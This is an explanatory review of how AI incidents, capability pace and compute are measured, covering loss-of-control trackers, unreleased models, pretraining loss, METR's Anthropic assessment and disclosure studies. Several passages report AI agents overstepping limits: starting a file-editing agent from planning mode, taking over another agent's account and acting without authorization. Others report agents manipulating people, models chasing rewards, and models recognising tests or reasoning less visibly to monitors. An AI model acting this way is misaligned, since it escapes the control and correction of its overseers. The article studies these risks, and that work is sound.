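On the researchers' assumptions, the annual total of harmful conversations rose in 2025, but the monthly number fell in the second half of the year. It would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July, then fallen to around 120,000 by the end of the year, below the 2024 average of 200,000 a month. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

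### A clearer case and some unclassifiable ones

The evidence on driverless cars is stronger because the crash figures and the mileage come from different sources. US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most involving only property damage. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On these figures, crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The researchers estimate a 91% chance that the crash rate is really falling.

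The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork. The researchers scaled up Waymo's published mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using 68% alone would reduce the industry's mileage to about 137 million and raise the crash rate to 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

Deliberate harm is much harder to measure, because most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were causing more data breaches. In annual reports from the telecom company Verizon, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved companies of unknown size, and the organizations that supply Verizon's data change from year to year. No source separated attacks that used AI from those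 that didn't.

Exposure was even less certain. Nearly all the incidents that Verizon recorded at large financial companies were successful breaches, probably because companies deal with failed attacks internally. The researchers thought that attacks were increasing but had no defensible way to estimate by how much, so they gave no figure.

Investment scams that use deepfakes were also unclassifiable. Complaints to the FBI about all kinds of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI's 2025 report, the first with a section on AI, counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, and there is no comparable figure for 2024. AIID had 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but a language model's estimate of the number of victims in the 2025 entries ranged from 23 to 970,166.

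A change in reporting could explain the whole increase in complaints. Older research suggests that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If publicity about scams raised that share to 7.3%, complaints would rise from 48,000 to 73,000 with no increase in victims. Nobody knows how many people scammers approached. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean people were getting better at spotting scams, but they don't treat this as a finding.

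### The jump in loss-of-control reports

The Loss of Control Observatory's count of cases nearly doubled between June and July 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) was typical of the coverage. But the near doubling owes a lot to the choice of June for comparison:

| Period in 2026 | Cases per day |
|---|---|
| March peak | 10.5 |
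| June | 5.3 |
| July | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August | 11.3 |

June had unusually few reported cases. July's count was slightly below the March peak, and August's record was only 8% above that peak, according to figures from IT之家. People probably used AI agents much more in August than in March, and if so, the number of reported cases per use may well have fallen.

Reporting may have changed too. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unauthorized actions during testing. A programmer who has just read about rogue agents is probably more likely to post a screenshot of one. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely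 people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

The Observatory's researchers had tried to adjust for attention in their earlier study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 between the first month of data, in October and November 2025, and the last, in February and March 2026. Posts that passed the initial screening for possible scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 still leaves an increase by a factor of about 2.9, so more discussion of scheming can't easily explain the whole rise in incidents.

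Greater use could still account for the rest of the increase. During those months, developers released several models designed to work as agents, and OpenClaw, a free tool for running agents. If people gave agents about three times as many tasks, incidents could have risen this much without each task becoming riskier. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no data on total use, and they accept that their figures can't reliably show whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

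The claim that a growing proportion of recent cases show severe deception is more interesting than the total, because the proportion would stay the same if people simply posted more cases of every kind. But news about deceptive agents could prompt people to post those cases in particular, so the claim is only a reason to investigate.

### What incidents reveal about capability

One well-documented incident can prove that an AI system is capable of a particular behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence". In one, Google's Gemini was in a planning-only mode and reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change files. In another, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over a different agent's account and continued posting. Researchers had previously seen similar behavior mainly in experiments, which critics could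 dismiss as contrived.

Better evidence for the first example would strengthen that proof much more than ten further examples would. A screenshot may be fake or leave out an instruction that explains what the agent did. The case of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer is more convincing because the maintainer described it publicly and the agent's owner later shared its instructions. Even a well-documented case shows only that one system did something once, under particular conditions.

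The number of incidents doesn't measure capability, partly because some incidents happen when a model isn't capable enough. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked it to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. The tool misinterpreted the request and deleted everything on the drive, including years of photographs. A more capable model might have deleted only the cache. Mistakes like this should become rarer as models improve, while deceptions that require planning could become more common. The total might then stay flat even though capabilities had changed greatly.

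The damage an AI system causes often depends on what people allow it to control. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that amount. The mistake required only access to the money and poor judgment. If the same model controlled more money, its mistakes would cost more even though it was no more capable.

Incidents are also a poor guide to when a capability appeared. An incident is recorded only if someone gives a capable model the opportunity to act, notices what it does and publishes the evidence. The first recorded case therefore shows only that the capability existed by then. A lack of recorded cases is even weaker evidence about what models can do. For example, the Observatory found no models deliberately underperforming on tests, but its researchers expected none because they were looking at ordinary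 use.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, avoids some of these problems by considering where a behavior has appeared. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, from 0 to 4. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 applies when there are isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. A thousand posts on X about similar behavior would not automatically raise the level.

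In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. IST asked whether the leading companies had crossed a shared capability threshold. Because models from two companies behaved similarly, a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. But the incidents became public within weeks of one another, and the first disclosures may have led people to look for more. Giving older and newer models the same tasks and the same access would be a much better test of whether their capabilities had changed.

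## How much of the pace of AI development can outsiders see?

Outsiders can give older and newer models the same tasks only if they can use the newest ones. By late November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were stronger than anything they offered to the public. The "pace" of AI development can therefore mean three different things:

| Kind of pace | Usual evidence | Who can measure it |
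|---|---|---|
| **Public capability:** how fast the best released models improve | Benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), time horizons | Anyone who can use the models |
| **Internal capability:** how fast the best models inside companies improve | The same tests, run before release | The company and any evaluators it admits |
| **Research speed-up:** how much faster AI makes AI research | Staff surveys, internal records, changes in the rate of progress | The company and any evaluators it admits, with much more guesswork |

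Public trackers measure the capability of publicly available models. They provide little information about the capability of companies' internal models or the pace of research, which can change at different rates. If a company delays a release, its public models stay the same while its internal models keep improving. A research team can also run twice as many experiments without its models improving twice as fast.

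Even the capabilities of public models are becoming harder to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested these models for METR, the nonprofit that publishes time-horizon estimates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and "getting harder to measure".

### Unreleased models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on Claude models going back to 2023, including three that Anthropic had not released. The article is Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A Chinese technology outlet listed the scores from its charts in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They use AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

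| Month in 2026 | Released model | Unreleased model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Fable 5.2, the best released Claude model in November, was weaker than a model Anthropic already had in September. The gap grew over these months, but three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the gap will shrink whenever Anthropic releases its best model.

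The length of the public's lag depends on the assumed rate of progress. The score of the best released Claude model rose by 9.5 points between June and November. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap is about three and a half months of progress. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the industry, it would be six months, if a point means the same on both scales.

The scales differ somewhat, since Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on AECI may therefore mean very little.

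### Kaplan's correction on training compute

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, and public estimates had typically been too high. The figure covers all stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have used more. Nesov also revised an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models, and the revision shows how moderate errors can combine into a large one. The last row applies the formula from Epoch's method, 6 × parameters × tokens:

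| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

The parameter count fell by less than a third, but the compute fell by about three quarters. An error in the parameter count enters the formula twice, because the number of tokens is a multiple of the number of parameters. Neither set of figures comes from Anthropic.

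A fourfold error equals about a year of growth in training compute and falls within the tenfold margin that Epoch attaches to its "likely" estimates. The direction of the error matters more, because averaging over many models can't correct a consistent overestimate.

Many forecasts treat a model's capability as the result of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from each operation. Outsiders can test the model's capability, so if they overestimate its training compute, they will underestimate its algorithmic efficiency.

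Suppose that models improved over two years as much as they would have from a 120-fold increase in compute alone. A forecaster who believes that compute grew 12-fold will attribute the remaining factor of 10 to better algorithms, while one who believes it grew only 3-fold will attribute a factor of 40 to them. If companies could no longer afford bigger training runs, the first forecaster would expect progress to slow by about half, and the second by about a quarter, on the logarithmic scale that such forecasts usually use.

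The correction therefore weakens forecasts that progress will stall because training runs stop growing. Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and generating training data. Satellite images of data centers are therefore still useful for estimating a company's resources, even if the size of one training run is now a poor guide to the resulting model's capabilities.

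The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. A company that never trained large models would get only the smaller gain. Davidson suspects that this effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress, and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

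The correction also affects plans to monitor AI development by watching large computer clusters. backslashN worries about the Plan A proposal, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, more clusters would be big enough. Nesov replied that whether this is a problem depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which could still be 10²⁶ operations or more.

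### Can pretraining loss show the pace?

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had argued for a different measure two weeks earlier. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the raw model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the raw model predicts text it hasn't seen:

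loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower loss is better. Perplexity, the term in the title of Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is the same measurement on another scale. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%.

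OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November reached a loss of 0.732. Its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra equals about two months of progress at the recent rate, or 16 months at the earlier rate.

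#### The case for loss

The argument for tracking loss is that it reflects a very wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not pass a limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read.

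Loss is an imprecise warning of new capabilities. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but the number doesn't indicate which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in a collection of reactions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

#### The case against a limit based on loss

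Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. Several models have almost the same loss and very different capabilities:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

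Much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also can't be used to rank companies. Claude's figures in the table are much lower because Anthropic measures loss differently, so they don't show that Claude predicts text better.

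A company could also easily cheat by changing the last part of pretraining in a way that raised the loss but left the finished product just as good. To lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

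Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, misaligned behavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which Kaplan conceded, according to 机器之心.

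#### An outside test

Ivanov tested the main objection on 19 open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure. The method was to predict each model's ECI from its loss and release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Among models with equal loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year (the value of *c*). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued at a fixed loss. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which partly answers a complaint that OpenAI had tested its models only on code.

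A limit on loss would therefore have slowed these models' progress by at most about half. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move staff and computers from pretraining to whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, and outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. The evidence in the table supports using loss together with other measures. According to Mowshowitz, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so anyone following only loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those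 years.

### Anthropic's figures on AI-led research

In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish more detail about how AI tools were speeding up its work. In June, the company's *When AI builds itself* reported data it had not previously released. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, and Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

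Neither figure measures the speed of research. Suppose an engineer spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking the results. If every project needs both, even instant coding can only double the number of projects. METR's Thomas Kwa used this kind of bottleneck to analyze the eightfold figure. An increase that large suggests engineers now write a lot of code that wouldn't previously have been worth the effort. Some of it tests good ideas, but much of it may test poor ones. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

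Measures of how a company divides its computing power have a different weakness, which is that they depend on what counts as capabilities work. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies can't escape a limit by relabeling projects. A company that used a narrower definition could report a much lower share for capabilities without changing its work.

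### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a company can collect better evidence than the statistics the company chooses to share. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Claude but no payment.

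Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some news coverage left out part of this finding. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

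The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, where scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only errors in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

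METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. But the estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave these polls little weight. An experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a computer, and may still fail.

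#### A rival explanation from public data

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still poor at the time.

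This fits the timing in late 2025, when METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part. It can't easily explain all of 2026, because Anthropic's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, has been falling faster too. The loss fell by roughly 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, then by 0.025 (from 0.250 to 0.225) in the seven months to November 2026, counting unreleased models. Something also improved pretraining, though the loss figures don't show whether AI was responsible.

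### Independence against access

Anyone can check nostalgebraist's argument because the ECI scores are public, but hardly anyone can check METR's. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose where redactions mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

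The access still let METR make corrections that no public tracker could have made. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, as Brinsa reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

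METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, so these disagreements are the best evidence that METR kept its independence. They don't show what METR would have concluded from data that Anthropic declined to share.

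Outsiders can check OpenAI's 13 loss figures less fully than a public tracker but more fully than a private assessment. Anybody can repeat Cotra and Denain's calculation and confirm that the figures imply a sevenfold acceleration, but outsiders have to trust that OpenAI reported them correctly. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz. Publishing loss on a shared set of new texts, with an evaluator present for the test, would remove much of that doubt without revealing how either company trains its models.

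Some of the secrecy may also be temporary. After METR's assessment came out, Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, guessed that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's loss figures. Anthropic published those figures within a month. If Calvin was right, a company could let evaluators release redacted evidence after a fixed delay, once it is too old to help a competitor.

Another gap in what METR can see is Anthropic's unreleased models, which it neither requested nor received permission to use. According to 机器之心, both Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test such models directly. They could check a company's internal scores by rerunning the tests, as Epoch does for public models.

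## What have researchers and policymakers done with this data?

Few researchers have METR's access to AI companies, so most start from public records. Some have used incident databases to check what companies tell investors, and to study how AI harms children and how people respond when AI goes wrong. Policymakers also cite trackers, but it is much harder to show that a tracker changed what they did.

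### Do companies warn investors?

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks in filings to investors, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be held liable for misstatements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with AI incidents to see whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm their systems later caused.

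Researchers combined the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor and merged duplicate records, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. SEC-registered companies had supplied or deployed the AI in 2,230 of them. For 1,901 of those, the researchers had filings from before and after the incident. They then used language models to assign each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, to one of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

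Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching worked. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned that type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk Alphabet did not mention in its filings before or after.

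| When the company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in its next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the reason is financial. The victim of a crash can sue, but no particular person has a claim when the press as a whole gets weaker.

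Companies had warned in advance about 1% of the social harms. To test whether this could happen if companies listed AI risks more or less at random, with system failures happening to come up more often, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance about 29% of the social harms.

The overall figure of 50% is less reliable because it depends on how closely a warning has to match an incident. If the researchers used the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 subdomains, 42% of incidents would have no matching disclosure. If they counted any warning about AI harm, 26% would have none. A stricter test would raise the figure above 50%, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI.

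Disclosure also appears to have improved. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of the new disclosures may be boilerplate, as happened after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011. Companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

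Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their own filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, got a similar result with a method they had registered in advance. They matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 with 21 US-listed companies. They then read each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident and graded the strongest mention, from a specific reference to the incident down to nothing related. Four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) got a specific reference. Both studies use the same incident database and source of filings, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

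Neither result shows that companies broke the law. A misleading image in Google Search may embarrass Alphabet without mattering to its investors. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what incidents cost them, so they can't tell whether a company left out an incident because it cost little or kept quiet about an expensive one. The comparison also leaves out private companies, which is a big gap because OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

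### Child safety and benchmarks

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or endangered someone under 18. The researchers recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the one failure most directly involved:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
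| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behavior | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model can't predict most of the documented ways AI harms children. One of their examples is a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. A safety test that judges one reply at a time could miss this danger, because the relationship as a whole can do harm even if no single reply breaks a rule.

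The argument is plausible, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test it. Despite the title, they ran no benchmarks and did not compare incidents with models' scores, so they haven't shown that models that passed safety tests later harmed children. The Agent Incident Registry's comparison of its incidents with an actual benchmark's test cases is stronger evidence that tests leave something out.

The split between causes also depends on the rule of assigning one failure to each incident. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The researchers correctly classify this as misuse, but the app also lacked an obvious safeguard, because it would make a nude image of anyone in a photograph. The researchers' agreement on failures was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.8 for firm conclusions, so they call these findings provisional.

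The total may also count some events more than once, because 1,143 of the incidents (86%) came from the OECD's monitor, which Mengesha and colleagues found can list one event several times. Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates but acknowledge that related events may still appear separately.

The study also cannot rank harms by how common they are in children's lives. Sexualization and sexual exploitation make up 447 incidents, a third of the total. Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event for a journalist to report, so it could affect far more children and still appear less often in the data.

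### What happens after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. They gave a language model one news article for each of 9,705 database entries and asked it to list the responses described there. The model found at least one response in about 6,900 articles, then sorted the responses into 32 types.

The researchers started with MIT's 23 types of safeguard, which came from published frameworks. They added nine more, including lawsuits, compensation, product withdrawals and denial, to fit what the articles described. At least one of the nine appeared in 77–81% of the classified entries, depending on the database.

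The nine additions overstate what MIT's older list was missing, since four of them, including the most common one, incident investigation, are finer divisions of safeguards already on it. The more telling result is that courts, police or regulators took action in 34–45% of the classified entries. MIT's list had no separate category for these outside actions because it covers what an organization can do to reduce risk.

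The model found no response in 5% of AIID's entries, 18% of AIAAIC's and 35% of the OECD's. These aren't the shares of organizations that did nothing, because they include articles that didn't describe an actual AI incident. The model also read only the first article linked to each entry, so it would miss a fix or a lawsuit that came later.

A reported response may never have happened or may not have lasted. The news site CNET told staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Popchanovska and colleagues count announcements the same as completed actions, and did not measure whether any response reduced harm or prevented a repeat. Denials make up only about 1% of the labels, probably an undercount, because a company that stays silent gives journalists little to write about.

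Some labels are also wrong. One entry is about ChatGPT falsely accusing a Norwegian man of killing two of his sons. Its label indicates that someone restricted the AI system involved, but the article refers to Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. A few such errors make little difference to totals across thousands of entries, but anyone studying a particular case should read the article.

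### From citation to influence

A tracker influences policy least when it is only cited, more when it shapes a definition or a legal threshold, and most when somebody makes a different decision because of it.

The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, charts reported AI incidents from 2012 to 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, has a less direct link to the incident data. Mengesha and colleagues cite it to support their point that people still monitor AI harm with raw incident counts. This suggests that the experts knew the databases' limits, but it doesn't show that they relied on the data for their conclusions.

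*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to a new regulation in New York, also uses deployment data. It cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on AI agent tools. Half of the agents people had downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang use this to argue for independent incident reporting that goes beyond the most advanced models. Downloads don't show how often people use a tool, but they do show that capable agents have spread well beyond the leading companies.

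In *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation, the OECD describes its own monitor as widely used by policymakers and researchers. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that they have acted on the data.

The OECD's definitions are a better example of influence. According to the OECD post that introduced its monitor, its expert group on AI incidents included the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that maintains AIID. The group reviewed existing terms, then worked on the shared definitions published in 2024. The OECD also planned to use evidence from the monitor to design a common format for reporting incidents across countries, and it proposed one in 2025.

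This belongs in the second grade, because people who ran a tracker helped to write the definitions. But the OECD's definitions still differ from AIID's on near misses, which AIID counts as incidents and the OECD calls hazards. Governments can ignore the reporting format. Mengesha and colleagues also found that there was still no agreed way to analyze incident data or compare it over time.

Evidence is lacking for the third grade. Allmendinger and colleagues describe several companies that changed course after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after a crash in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Regulators, courts and the press pressured these companies to act, and the databases only recorded what happened.

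Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that The Future Society, a nonprofit focused on AI governance, called for a US national database of AI incidents, and that several research organizations have supported the idea. Such a database would build on the trackers' example, but the proposal doesn't show that existing data changed the government's position.

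Some influence of this kind would be invisible. For example, if an engineer cancels a product after looking up an old failure in AIID, there would be no incident to record and probably no public announcement.

### Compute thresholds in law

Two laws use training compute to identify models that need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

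Epoch AI's estimates of training compute can show roughly how many models a threshold would cover and how quickly that number is growing. The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about 19 months of growth in training compute at the rate Epoch measured.

Epoch's estimates are much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is over the line. Each has a margin of error, so an outsider can be reasonably sure that a model exceeds the threshold only if the lowest likely value does:

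| Epoch's confidence label | Margin of error | Estimate needed to clear 10²⁵ | Estimate needed to clear 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

For example, a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ means the true figure is probably between 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵, so the model could be above or below the European threshold. A regulator could use the estimate as a reason to ask the developer for the real number, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty.

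Compute is also only a proxy for capability, and better estimates would not change that. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even though some of them advanced the frontier. This suggests that California's threshold can miss very capable models.

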